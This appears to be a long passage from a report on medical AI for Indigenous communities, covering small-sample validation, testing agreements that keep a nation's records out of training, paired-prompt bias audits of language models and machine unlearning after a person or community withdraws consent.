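The Aboriginal perinatal model is at an earlier stage. Its developers trained it on 288 mothers at six sites in Western Australia to identify those who scored high on a five-question distress scale. The best version had an accuracy of 86.7% and an AUROC of 0.934, according to *The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI*. These figures are probably too optimistic.

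First, the developers chose the model's inputs before they separated the training data from the test data. An algorithm searched all 288 mothers' answers to 345 questions for the questions that best predicted distress, and the team and health practitioners cut its top 31 to 20. The mothers in the test set had already influenced which questions the model used. With more questions than mothers, some questions will match the outcome by luck. The developers could have prevented the test mothers from influencing the selection by repeating it inside each training set.

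Second, they tried three ways of making synthetic data, in eight amounts, with five kinds of model. They selected the best of these 120 combinations by its results on the test data. Synthetic data raised accuracy from 83.6% to 86.7%, or about 9 more correct predictions per 288 mothers, and barely changed the AUROC.

The developers present the work as exploratory and say it isn't ready for clinical use. They didn't test calibration, and the sample was too small to compare mothers by age or region. The data also had no site labels, so the developers couldn't train on five sites and test on the sixth. That would have been the most useful next test, because the model would have to work at new clinics.

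### What ten patients can show

The eICU shock cohort has 262 Native American stays. If a developer with permission to use them sets aside the usual 20% for testing, the test set has about 52. Suppose the patient goes into shock in 10 of those stays and the model flags 8. Its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% interval (the range of true values reasonably consistent with this result) runs from about 49% to 94%, so the model might miss half of such patients or almost none.

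Even if the model flagged all 10 patients with shock, the confidence interval would start at about 72%, so no result from 10 patients can show that sensitivity is at least 80%. To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points either way, the developer would need about 250 patients with shock, or a test set of about 1,300 stays at the same rate of shock.

Goklish and colleagues had the same problem with far more records. Of nearly 27,000 visits, only 102 had the outcome, and these came from just 55 patients, so the 95% interval for the model's sensitivity ran from 64.8% to 91.5%. A test report should therefore give the number of patients with the outcome as well as the total number of patients.

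Cross-validation makes better use of a small sample. The developer splits the patients into, for example, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth and repeats until every patient has been in a test set once. With all 262 stays used for testing, about 50 would involve shock. If the model detected 40 of them, the interval would narrow to roughly 67% to 89%. All of one patient's stays must go in the same part, or the model will be tested on patients it was trained on. Cross-validation also tests five slightly different models, none of which is exactly the one the hospital will use.

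Several nations could also each test the model and combine their counts of the patients it caught and missed, as separate variant libraries can combine theirs. For something like suicide risk, though, good combined results could hide a failure in one community.

With only 10 cases, a clinician from the community can also read the records of the two patients the model missed. If both came from a remote clinic that doesn't run a particular blood test, the developer has found a pattern that the 80% figure doesn't show. The developer should also decide before the test what result would stop the release, because a bad result from a small sample is easy to explain away afterwards.

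### Allowing testing while refusing training

A nation can test whether a model works for its members without letting the developer train on their records, because running a finished model does not change its parameters. The nation can run the model on its own server or in a secure research environment, compare the predictions with what happened to its patients, and send the developer a page of results.

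Haroz and colleagues' study came close to this. They got the models' code from published articles, a public repository and the original research teams, and took them to the tribe's data. In the 2026 study, the records were on a secure platform at Johns Hopkins University under an agreement with the Indian Health Service. A nation that wants possession of its records as well as control would need its own server and someone to run the test.

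Recalibration goes beyond testing because it uses patients' outcomes to adjust the model's scores, so a nation that has agreed only to testing should decide on it separately. The nation could keep the recalibration curve, a table that converts one score into another, and apply it in its own clinics. The developer's parameters then stay the same, and the nation's patients still get accurate risk estimates.

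Repeated testing can also become a form of training. Suppose a developer sends 20 versions of a model, each with a true sensitivity of 70%, and the nation tests them on the same 10 patients with shock. If the versions make independent errors, there is about a 96% chance that at least one will catch 9 or 10 patients by luck. A developer who released that version would have used the nation's data to choose it, and would advertise a sensitivity of at least 90% when the true figure is 70%.

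A testing agreement could include these terms:

- The developer sends one finished version, and the nation or someone it appoints runs it.
- Only totals leave the server, and the nation sees the full results before the developer does.
- The developer may not use the results to tune the model or pick a version without further permission.
- The nation decides whether a publication may name it.

The last term matters because an accuracy study also reports how common an illness is. Haroz and colleagues name the tribe, but the 2026 paper refers only to a single tribal community. Both papers leave out very small counts to protect patients, so the nation should ask for the unpublished version.

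Testing is useful even if the nation won't provide data to fix the faults it finds, because some faults can be fixed without more training data. Haroz and colleagues fixed calibration using local outcomes, and the better of their two models was trained on few Native patients. A developer can also use the result to warn doctors or withhold the model from a clinic. If the developer intends to advertise a good result, the nation has a reasonable claim to a fee for producing it.

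### Representational harm in clinical answers

Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed, for example through stereotypes, erasure or false claims about its biology. In medicine it can also affect treatment, because a doctor who reads a stereotype may look for the wrong disease.

One example is assuming alcohol use. A First Nations man goes to hospital with stomach pain, and the model's summary adds "probably alcohol-related" although the notes don't mention drinking. Another is assuming that a patient won't follow treatment. A model may call a woman "non-compliant" when the record shows only that she missed two appointments at a clinic four hours away by road.

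*Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested nine large language models on medical notes with and without stigmatising language. All nine tended to recommend less intensive care when the notes contained it. The experiment concerns wording rather than Indigenous identity, but it suggests that a careless summary written by one model could affect the advice a patient gets from another.

False racial biology is the claim that a difference between groups is innate when it has a social cause. In the Australian intensive-care data, Indigenous patients died slightly more often overall, but Plečko and colleagues found that they were more likely to survive than non-Indigenous patients with similar age, diagnosis and severity of illness. A model that uses Indigenous status as an input could learn this pattern and wrongly attribute it to natural resilience in its written explanations.

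Plečko and colleagues doubt the biological explanation. The survival advantage appeared in medical admissions, but a biological advantage should also appear in surgical admissions. They also found the same pattern among African-American patients in Boston, whose ancestry is quite different. Indigenous Australians were 2.8 times as likely as others to enter intensive care for a medical reason. The researchers think that people with poor access to primary care end up in intensive care with conditions that a local doctor could have treated earlier, so the Indigenous group includes more patients who were likely to survive anyway.

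Treating many Indigenous nations as one is a form of erasure. A model might give an Inuk patient advice drawn from research on a tribe in Arizona, or recommend "traditional healing" without specifying which tradition. Models can also leave out Indigenous people. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a review, reports that model-written cases for teaching the care of older patients included few Indigenous people.

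Some records describe people only by their deficits. Quiroz de la Sierra (2026), in *A Guide to Constructing Indigenous Statistical Spaces for Prevention Science Research*, points out that electronic health records leave out protective factors such as cultural identity, ties between generations and traditional healing. A model's summary of such a record can be accurate in every line and still portray the patient as a list of diagnoses and missed appointments.

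### The paired-prompt method

A paired-prompt test gives the model the same case twice and changes only the patient's identity. If the answer changes, the identity or random variation caused it. The test needs these steps:

1. Write a set of cases, and have a clinician confirm that the right answer doesn't depend on the patient's identity.
2. Make copies that add the identity, and others that add a neutral sentence of similar length.
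3. Run every version several times with the same settings. Run the original again unchanged, to see how often the model contradicts itself.
4. Count the flips, the cases in which the answer changes. Count separately the harmful flips, in which a right answer becomes wrong.
5. Test whether harmful flips outnumber helpful ones by more than luck would explain.
6. Have people read the text for stereotypes that the counts can't detect.

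The unchanged rerun in step 3 is easy to leave out, but it shows how much a model's output varies by chance. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an experiment by Bellibatlu and colleagues that reran identical prompts in clinical agents built on six models. Between 2.5% and 23.7% of actions changed, depending on the model. A flip rate of 8% could therefore indicate bias in one model but be within the variation between identical runs of another.

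Many audits signal identity with a patient's name, but this is less reliable for Indigenous patients, who often have English, French or Spanish names. Naming the patient's nation is clearer. A remote address or an Indigenous clinic is realistic, but either can change the right answer, because a doctor should think differently about a patient who is a day's travel from a hospital.

### Studies that name Indigenous patients

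Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri (2026), in *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*, applied the method to 150 medical licensing exam questions. They used a language model to add cultural details for three groups, including Indigenous Canadians. Some versions changed how the question identified the patient, some added context such as a traditional event, and some did both. A clinician checked that the correct answer stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly when it gave only an answer. The last three columns show the results for the Indigenous versions.

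| Model | Original | Neutral sentence | Identity | Context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 90.7 | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 87.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 72.0 | 72.7 | 68.0 | 70.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.7 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 58.7 |
| MedGemma 4B | 54.0 | 52.7 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 49.3 |

Every model did worst when the question had both kinds of detail, with losses ranging from 2 points for Llama to 6.7 for DeepSeek-R1 compared with the neutral version. Losses were similar for the other two groups, Middle Eastern Muslims and Southeast Asians, so the problem isn't specific to Indigenous patients. The researchers found explanations that relied on an assumption that a disease was more common in the group, or that blamed a diet or lifestyle the question never mentioned.

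When the researchers also asked the models to explain their answers, GPT-5.2 answered 134 of the 147 original questions correctly, and 129 when the patient was Indigenous and the question had both kinds of detail. Its answer changed on 14 questions: nine went from right to wrong, four from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. If the Indigenous details made no difference, changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 would happen about 27% of the time. On this evidence alone, GPT-5.2's lower score could be due to chance.

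The evidence is stronger for the five models together, because all of them lost accuracy. A statistical test gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴, meaning that chance alone would almost never produce such differences. That value is surprisingly low for gaps of a few questions, so the researchers' confidence intervals are a better guide. The interval for DeepSeek-R1's loss on the Indigenous questions excluded zero.

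The study also didn't include equally detailed versions about a majority-culture patient, such as a man who falls ill at a Christmas service, so some of the loss may come from distracting detail of any kind. GPT-5.2 both took the test and judged which explanations relied on culture. Two people labelled 50 explanations and mostly agreed with each other, but the paper doesn't report how often GPT-5.2 agreed with them. Developers have since released newer models, and anyone using one would have to run the test again.

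In *Dr. Bias*, Kondrup and Imouza (2025) measured how easy medical advice from Llama 3 8B is to read. They described 84 kinds of patient to the model, varying age, sex and ethnic group, and collected 500 answers for each, or 42,000 in all. They scored the answers for reading ease on a scale where most ordinary text falls between 0 and 100, and lower scores mean harder text. The answers for American Indian and Alaska Native patients were the hardest to read in every medical category, followed closely by those for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. On mental health, the answers for American Indian and Alaska Native patients averaged −8.7.

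Almost nobody could read text with that score easily, but the averages for men and women were also below 6. The scores may be low partly because the formula treats a long list without full stops as one sentence. Each kind of patient had its own set of questions, so the comparison isn't strictly paired. The study measured the wording of the advice but not its accuracy. It used one small model, and it grouped hundreds of nations under a single label, which is a form of the merging described above.

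### Evidence from other groups

Much of the earlier research concerns Black patients. Young and Matthews report that in 2023 Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial chatbots nine questions about race-based medical myths, five times each. Every chatbot repeated at least some debunked claims. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* cites a study in which researchers asked GPT-4 to describe a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and it made the patient Black 97% of the time.

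Later results are mixed. Young and Matthews gave 24 configurations of 17 models the same pain cases with the patient's race and sex changed. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference in any of the 1,386 comparisons. Without the correction, about 69 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. But one configuration gave the reference patient, a white man, the high opioid dose in 6% of its responses and another did so in 93%, so the choice of model affected treatment far more than the patient's race or sex did.

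This is reassuring for pain treatment, but it doesn't show that the models treat Indigenous patients fairly. Young and Matthews expected bias mainly against Black and Hispanic patients. A stereotype about alcohol would be more likely to appear in a case of liver disease or confusion. An audit for Indigenous patients should use cases where the known stereotypes could cause harm.

### Who should judge the text

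Counting flips won't detect a correct answer that insults the patient. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) reprints a checklist by Pfohl and colleagues for judging paired answers together. Reviewers can use it to look for answers that are inaccurate for some groups, use stereotypes, leave out structural causes of ill health, accept a biased question without correcting it, or could lead to someone missing out on care.

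Clinicians can judge whether an answer is medically right, but members of the nation can better recognise a stereotype about themselves. At least two people should score each pair of answers independently, and the developer should publish how often they agreed. A language model can pick out which of thousands of answers they should read first, but it may miss the same problems as the model being tested. Reviewers will read insults about their own community, so the developer should pay them and let them stop whenever they want.

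Disagreement between reviewers is useful too. One Elder may welcome a question about traditional medicine that another finds intrusive. In that case the model can ask the patient whether she wants to discuss the subject.

### Would more Indigenous data fix the fault?

Developers often respond to a bad test result by asking for more data. This gives them a reason to press communities for records, so they should first find out what caused the result.

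| Fault | Likely cause | Would more Indigenous data help? | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks too high or too low | Illness or record-keeping differs from the training site | A little, to recalibrate | Recalibrate with local outcomes |
| Patients ranked badly | Predictors that depend on one hospital's coding | Sometimes | Use predictors that mean the same everywhere |
| Harmless gene variants look dangerous | Missing reference genomes | Yes | A background variant library |
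| Assumed drinking or non-compliance | Stereotypes in training text and notes | Not if the notes repeat them | Tell the model to use only recorded facts |
| False racial biology | A social difference mistaken for an innate one | No | Check how patients came to be in the data |
| Nations merged into one | A single label | Not under the same label | Record the nation, with permission |
| Deficit-only descriptions | Forms that never ask about strengths | Only if it includes strengths | Change the form |
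| Advice that is hard to read | The model's default style | No | Set a reading level and check it |

The suicide-risk studies are the best evidence that a model's design can matter more than its training data. Training on the facility's own records raised the AUROC by about 0.02, while choosing MHRN's model over Vanderbilt's raised it by 0.13. This may not hold for scans or genomes, where a model has to learn patterns that nobody can list in advance.

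Instructions help with some faults. When Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri asked for a short explanation before the answer, GPT-5.2 no longer lost any accuracy on questions that only identified the patient as Indigenous, but it still lost 3.4 points when the question had both kinds of detail. Telling the model to ignore identity altogether would be a mistake, since a doctor may need to know about a gene variant that is common in the patient's nation or a medicine that her Indigenous health plan covers.

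More data can also make a fault worse. If doctors at a hospital often write "non-compliant" in Indigenous patients' notes, a model trained on ten times as many notes will learn the habit more thoroughly. If the recorded outcomes are wrong, for example because no one records the later illness of patients who discharge themselves from intensive care, more records will make the model more confident in its error. The developer needs better labels, which might mean following up 200 patients properly instead of collecting 20,000 more records.

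The perinatal programme's assessment asks mothers about their strengths as well as their worries, and "Makes Family Proud" was the third most influential of the model's 20 inputs. A standard hospital record would not have included this information. Adding such questions to routine care takes time, and some patients may not want a hospital to hold the answers, so the community should decide which ones to ask.

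A hospital could address a gap in sensitivity by flagging Indigenous patients at a lower risk score than others, but this relies on the Indigenous status field, which missed a third of Aboriginal patients in the New South Wales kidney registry. Patients missed by the field would still be flagged only at the higher score. Lowering the threshold for everyone avoids that problem but produces more false alarms.

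The developer should keep the test cases, scoring rules and results for every version of the model, because any change, including removing someone's records later, can affect accuracy for one group more than another.

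## Responding when a person or a community withdraws after training

A person who withdraws after a developer has trained a model may want up to four things: for the laboratory to destroy her blood sample, for the biobank to stop giving her data to new projects, for the hospital to delete her record, and for the developer to try to remove the record's influence from the model's parameters. Withdrawal procedures usually cover the sample, the record and future use, but rarely the parameters. If she doesn't specify what she wants, the developer should ask and tell her what each option leaves in place.

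| Request | Where a rule covers it | What remains if nobody does anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the sample | Biobanks' own procedures | The genome data from the sample |
| Stop future use | The European Health Data Space opt-out | The record, and every model already trained on it |
| Delete the record | Article 17 of the GDPR, if the data identifies her | What the models learned from it |
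| Remove the influence from the parameters | No settled rule, though regulators can order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model | Copies of the model that other people hold |

### What the rules require

UK Biobank offers participants three ways to withdraw. If a participant chooses "no further contact", it stops writing to her but goes on collecting information from her health records. Under "no further access", it collects nothing new, but researchers can still use what it has. It destroys her samples and information only if she chooses "no further use". The Hong Kong Genome Project stops analysing a person's data once she withdraws but destroys her samples early only if she asks, according to the Hong Kong Genome Institute's *Sample and Data Processing* page. Neither procedure includes returning the blood, which mattered most to the Havasupai.

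Until recently, researchers on UK Biobank's platform could choose whether to use a tool, introduced in October 2025, that removes withdrawn participants from their projects. UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* page announced that the platform's operator would enforce removal from 1 April 2026. Researchers lose access to files that include a withdrawn participant until they complete an update. The procedure covers files and databases, but the page doesn't mention models that researchers have already trained. Our Future Health, another large British health study, warns on its *How can I leave the programme?* page that even full withdrawal can't remove a person's data from some research.

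Article 17 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data, for example when they withdraw consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for processing the data. Research is exempt where erasure would seriously impair it. Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026) write in *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* that it is legally untested whether Article 17 extends to a model's parameters.

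The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed part of this question in its Opinion 28/2024. Regulators have to judge case by case whether a model still involves personal data. If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, regulators can impose a fine, restrict the processing or order the developer to erase some or all of the dataset. Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024) explains that they can also order the developer to erase the model, if that is proportionate. Velli (2024) adds that a regulator can order erasure without a complaint.

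The opinion helps Indigenous peoples less than it may seem to, because it deals with unlawful processing, whereas a person who withdraws has often given valid consent and later changed her mind. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* also notes that unlawful training shouldn't affect later use of a model that is truly anonymous. The test of anonymity concerns individuals, so, like UK Biobank's rule on sharing models, it doesn't consider harm to a group.

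The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) created the European Health Data Space to open health records to research and innovation across the EU. Patients are not asked for consent first, but Article 71 lets anyone opt out at any time without giving a reason, and opt back in later. Porter and colleagues point out that the opt-out applies only to future use, partly because tracing and removing data from finished models is so hard.

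The opt-out also belongs to individuals, so a Sámi parliament can't use it on behalf of the Sámi. Misek, Bencze and colleagues (2026), in *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out*, note that the opt-out covers data held in the country that provided the care and doesn't automatically carry over to other countries. A Sámi patient treated in both Sweden and Finland may therefore have to opt out twice. Member states can offer more detailed choices than a single yes or no, so a state could let patients refuse only AI training.

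In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models, a remedy called model disgorgement. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo storage company, agreed to delete the facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. Both companies were accused of breaking the law when they collected or used the data, so the orders are weak precedents for a person who withdraws valid consent, but more useful to a tribe whose members never validly consented.

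### What it means to remove a record's influence

Machine unlearning has a formal definition. Call the training data *D*, the forget set *F*, and the retain set *R*, which is everything in *D* except *F*. A training procedure *A* turns data into a model, so the original model is *A*(*D*). If the developer had never had the withdrawn records, it would have made *A*(*R*) instead. An unlearning procedure *U* starts with the original model and the forget set, and succeeds if

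*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) ≈ *A*(*R*),

where ≈ means that the two models behave almost identically. Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *REMEDI*, and add a privacy condition. The model's errors on forgotten records should look like its errors on records it has never seen, so a program that tries to tell the two apart should be right only half the time.

A model that meets this definition may still make accurate predictions about the person who withdrew. For example, a model retrained without one woman's record may still predict her diabetes correctly, because it learned the pattern from thousands of other patients. A model therefore also fails the definition if removing her record makes its predictions about her less accurate than the retrained model's.

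Singh, Singh and Arora (2026), in *To forget is to preserve*, tested several unlearning methods on a model that outlines brain tissue in MRI scans. They judged one method the best because performance on the forgotten patients' scans fell by 93% while accuracy on other patients' scans stayed at 84%. The other methods badly damaged the model for everyone. But by the formal definition of unlearning, the model should behave as if it had never seen the forgotten patients, so it should outline their brains about as well as anyone else's. The best method therefore failed too, and a patient who withdrew might get a useless result from her next scan.

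### Methods of removal

The simplest method is full retraining, in which the developer trains the model again from the beginning without the withdrawn records. This meets the definition, but it can take days or weeks for a large model. Chen and colleagues, who ran the experiment on deleting patients' data from trained models, call full retraining impractical in healthcare and mention that companies such as Google may receive millions of deletion requests a month.

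The comparison with Google is weak. UK Biobank describes the number of participants who have withdrawn as very small, and a hospital could collect the requests and retrain once every three months. Many medical models are also small, and Chen and colleagues retrained theirs repeatedly to compare with the unlearned versions. If a developer used the withdrawn records only to fine-tune another company's model, it can repeat the fine-tuning from that model without those records.

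Approximate unlearning changes the finished model directly, often within hours. The best-known version, gradient ascent, adjusts the parameters to increase the model's errors on the forget set, the reverse of training. This is risky, as the one-parameter model of disease severity shows. Training on Patients A and B moved *w* from 1 to 1.18, and without Patient A it would have ended at 1. One step of gradient ascent on Patient A's record, with the same step size as in training, lowers *w* to about 1.05, close to 1. A second step takes it to 0.87. Each step increases the error, which makes the next step larger, so after five steps *w* is about −0.22 and the model predicts negative severity.

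Other approximate methods try to prevent this. Some train the model on the retained records while it unlearns the withdrawn ones, and some freeze most of its layers. SCRUB, a widely tested method, trains the model to depart from its original answers on the withdrawn records and keep them on the rest. None of these methods guarantees that the withdrawn records no longer influence the model.

Certified unlearning guarantees, usually by adding random noise, that the unlearned model is close to one retrained without the withdrawn data. In one common form, no outcome may be more than *e*^ε times as likely from the unlearned model as from the retrained one, or the other way round. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, so the two are nearly indistinguishable. Porter and colleagues report that such guarantees exist mostly for simple models. The guarantees also tend to weaken for groups. Under differential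 privacy, the technique usually behind them, an ε of 0.1 for one person becomes 40 for a community of 400, and *e*^40 is so large that the guarantee is meaningless.

Some systems avoid the problem by keeping records out of the model's parameters. In a retrieval system, a language model searches a store of documents and reads the relevant ones before it answers a question. If the developer deletes a patient's documents and their entries in the search index, later answers can't draw on them. A nation could run the store on its own server. Porter and colleagues warn that old prompts, logs and any fine-tuning data may still contain the patient's information. Retrieval also suits questions about written records better than tasks such as reading scans, where the model has to learn from the images.

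Porter and colleagues recommend retraining small models in full by default, and doing the same for high-risk models when the number of deletions allows it. They advise developers who expect frequent or large deletions to divide the training data from the start. When a strong guarantee is necessary, they recommend using a certified method if one exists for that kind of model, and otherwise testing the result more strictly.

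Porter and colleagues regard approximate methods as a way to reduce risk, and think they may be inadequate when a person has withdrawn consent. The developer may then need to retrain or retire the model, or use a certified method. This is a sensible rule for Indigenous data, because a community that withdraws is asking for its authority to be respected, and probably reducing its data's influence on the model doesn't do that.

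### An example with 20 shards

In sharded training, the developer splits the records into groups called shards, trains a separate sub-model on each, and averages the sub-models' predictions. When a patient withdraws, the developer has to retrain only the sub-model for her shard. If the developer saved copies of that sub-model during training, it can restart from the last copy made before her record was used.

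If a developer splits 10,000 records into 20 shards of 500, one withdrawal means retraining one shard, or 5% of the work of full retraining. If 40 people scattered across the dataset withdraw together, each shard has about a 13% chance (0.95^40) of containing none of them. On average, the developer must retrain about 17 of the 20 shards, so sharding saves little. If the developer handles the 40 requests one at a time, it retrains a shard 40 times, which is as much work as training the whole system twice.

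Suppose a community withdraws all 400 of its records from the dataset. If the records are scattered across the shards, the developer will almost certainly have to retrain every shard. If they are all in one shard, the developer only has to retrain or drop that one.

Keeping a community's records in one shard makes it easier for the community to withdraw, but it also limits the records' influence on the combined model, which gives the community less reason to stay. Suppose a patient from the community has a pattern of symptoms that only the community's sub-model detects. That sub-model estimates a 90% chance of disease, and the other 19 each estimate 10%. The average is (0.9 + 19 × 0.1) ÷ 20, or 14%, so the system would probably miss her illness.

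The developer could instead train a shared model without the community's records, then fine-tune a separate copy on them for use in the community's clinics. If the community withdraws, the developer deletes the copy, and the shared model is unaffected. Until then, the community's patients get the full benefit of their data, but patients elsewhere get none. This may suit a nation that wants to control who uses its data, but not one that hopes to help related nations.

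Sharding also has practical drawbacks. Huang and Wang (2026), in *GRIN+*, point to the extra storage and computing it requires. Developers have to plan it before training, and running 20 sub-models takes more time and memory than running one, which could be a problem for a remote clinic with an old computer. Developers also need to know whose records are whose, so they couldn't put a nation's genomes in one shard if a database had already removed the nation's name.

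### What unlearning does to the gaps between groups

Chen and colleagues tested unlearning on four datasets. Two came from British emergency departments and were used to detect COVID-19, one comparing ethnic groups and the other comparing hospitals. The other two were eICU and MIMIC-IV, both American intensive-care collections. The researchers trained a model on each dataset, chose 1%, 5% or 10% of the training records at random to be forgotten, and applied five standard unlearning methods. They ran each experiment five times and also retrained the models without the forgotten records.

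Unfairness here is the standard deviation of sensitivity, or of the false positive rate, across groups. The table shows the largest increase in unfairness on each dataset, in percentage points, when the models forgot 5% of the records.

| Dataset and groups | Measure | Original model | Worst standard method | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British COVID-19 data, ethnic groups | False positive rate | 2.1 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
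| British COVID-19 data, hospitals | Sensitivity | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| eICU deaths, ethnic groups | Sensitivity | 4.1 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| MIMIC-IV deaths, ethnic groups | False positive rate | 3.1 | 5.3 | 2.7 |

The gap between hospitals grew the most, by 115%, though it was small to begin with. The gap between ethnic groups grew by up to 109%. Full retraining on the same remaining records changed the gaps much less, so the unlearning methods caused most of the damage, not the loss of data. But when the developers removed 10% of the combined British data, the gap between hospitals doubled to 2.6 points even in the retrained model.

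The standard methods also made the models less accurate. On the Oxford hospitals' data, SCRUB lowered the AUROC from 0.880 to 0.834 when it removed 5% of the records and to 0.799 when it removed 10%. The retrained models stayed at about 0.876.

The privacy results may matter more for Indigenous peoples. Chen and colleagues also tested whether a program could detect the forgotten records, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the Oxford data, the program scored between 0.73 and 0.80 after the standard methods forgot 1% of the records, but close to 0.5 after they forgot 10%. Removing a few records barely changes the model, so traces of them remain. Approximate unlearning therefore works worst for small withdrawals, and a single patient or a small nation usually accounts for well under 1% of a dataset.

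Chen and colleagues propose a method that removes conflicts between its goals. If forgetting some records would move one parameter by 3 and another by 1, and accuracy for the remaining patients depends only on the second, the method makes only the first change. It also drops changes that would widen the gaps between groups.

This method usually left smaller gaps than the original model had, but it still reduced accuracy. When it removed 10% of the eICU shock data, the gap in sensitivity between ethnic groups fell from 7.0 points to 4.8, but the AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.801, compared with 0.856 after retraining. On the Oxford data, the program still scored 0.75 after the method removed 1% of the records. It is a better approximate method, but retraining is still preferable where the developer has the resources for it.

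The researchers also suggest when to give up on unlearning and retrain the model. A fall in AUROC of 3–5% would call for closer monitoring, 5–10% for a decision about retraining, and more than 10% for immediate retraining. They acknowledge that these are rules of thumb. Overall AUROC can hide a failure for a small nation, so a hospital should also check subgroup performance after every deletion.

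### Tests on medical language models

Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) built *AMNESIA*, a larger test for language models. They took 8,820 de-identified patient notes from published case reports and used a language model to write eight questions about each. Half of the questions were about facts in the note, and half required reasoning from several facts. They trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model, on the notes and three-quarters of the questions, then used four methods to make it forget between 5% and 25% of the patients.

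When the researchers chose at random which patients the model should forget, the methods mostly failed in one of two ways. RMU and SimNPO kept the model useful but removed hardly anything, scoring below 0.15 on a scale of forgetting where 1 is complete. KL-Min scored above 0.9, but only because the model had collapsed into repeating itself. GradDiff appeared to balance forgetting and usefulness until the share of patients to be forgotten reached 20%, when the model collapsed as well. Even at 5%, the GradDiff model's answers contained medical terms from the forgotten patients' notes about as often as the RMU model's did.

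Davoudi and colleagues also asked questions that the model had not seen in training. For randomly chosen patients, the methods tended to suppress answers to the questions used in training, but new questions could still draw out the information in the notes. A nation checking whether a developer has removed its data should therefore write its own questions and not show them to the developer first.

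A second set of tests came closer to removing a group, because all the forgotten patients had the same disease. In the largest test, the model had to forget 2,205 of the 2,669 cancer patients. With RMU and SimNPO, scores for the remaining cancer patients fell from about 0.83 when the model forgot 441 patients to about 0.37 when it forgot 2,205. Scores for patients with other diseases stayed above 0.9. GradDiff and KL-Min left the model almost useless for the remaining cancer patients.

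This result suggests that if most members of a community withdraw, the model may become much worse for those who stay. The comparison isn't exact, since a nation's members have many different illnesses. *AMNESIA* also doesn't include a retrained model, which would show how much of the decline was unavoidable. A model retrained on the notes of the remaining 464 cancer patients would probably still answer questions about them, so the methods seem to have caused most of the decline.

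Sharma and colleagues' *REMEDI* test did include retraining. They trained two small medical language models to predict ten common diagnoses from hospital notes, then removed between 64 and 1,513 of about 30,000 training records. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. In one model's test with 128 records removed, the original model scored 0.60 on new patients and the retrained version 0.58. The score was 0.06 after gradient ascent alone and 0.62 after SCRUB.

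SCRUB looks much better here than in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but the privacy test could hardly have shown it failing. The original model scored only 0.04 before any unlearning, on a scale where 0 means that a program can't pick out the forgotten records and 1 means that it always can, so the model had apparently memorised little that this test could detect. After SCRUB, the model predicted the forgotten patients' diagnoses as well as it had before, while the retrained model did slightly worse. The same method can look good or bad depending on the model and the test, so a developer shouldn't rely on a published ranking.

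Huang and Wang explain why small groups are at particular risk. Many approximate methods estimate which parameters matter for the records that remain. Common diseases dominate these estimates, so the method may delete what the model needs to recognise a rare disease. Huang and Wang correct for this by giving rare classes more weight, and report good results on images of skin cancer, brain tumours and breast tumours. The same reasoning should apply to a gene variant that is common only in one small nation, though they didn't test that.

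### Handling a request

Porter and colleagues propose that hospitals treat unlearning like any other change to a clinical system, with a named person or committee in charge. For a withdrawal of Indigenous data, the process could run as follows:

1. Confirm what the person or nation wants and who has authority to ask for it.
2. Find every model, backup, fine-tuned version and service that used the records.
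3. Decide with the nation whether clinics may keep using the model in the meantime.
4. Move the records to a locked store so that nobody can use them for anything else.
5. Retrain the model or remove the influence by another agreed method.
6. Test overall accuracy, accuracy for each group and how easily someone can detect the forgotten records.
7. Delete the records and send the nation the results.

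Deleting the records comes last because most approximate methods need them, as does the privacy test. A developer who deletes a record on the day of the request may no longer be able to remove its influence. The nation should agree to the delay and set a limit, such as 30 days, since some people will want the record gone at once. If a record is deleted immediately, full retraining is the only sound choice because it doesn't need the withdrawn records.

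The developer should also keep a short, protected list of identifiers for people who have withdrawn, because the next delivery of hospital records may include their data again. The developer should use the list only to exclude that data.

Finding every copy of the data is the step most likely to go wrong. Porter and colleagues note that most health systems lack good tools for tracing data even through ordinary analyses. A hospital that buys its model from a company usually can't see the parameters and has to rely on the company's evidence that the withdrawal was carried out. The hospital should therefore make support for withdrawal a condition of signing the contract.

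### When a whole community withdraws

The Strong Heart Study, a long-running study of heart disease in American Indian communities, recruited 4,549 adults in Arizona, Oklahoma and the Dakotas between 1989 and 1991. Powers, Sanchez and colleagues (2019), in *Low-moderate arsenic exposure and respiratory in American Indian communities*, report that one Arizona community withdrew its consent in 2016, which left 3,516 participants.

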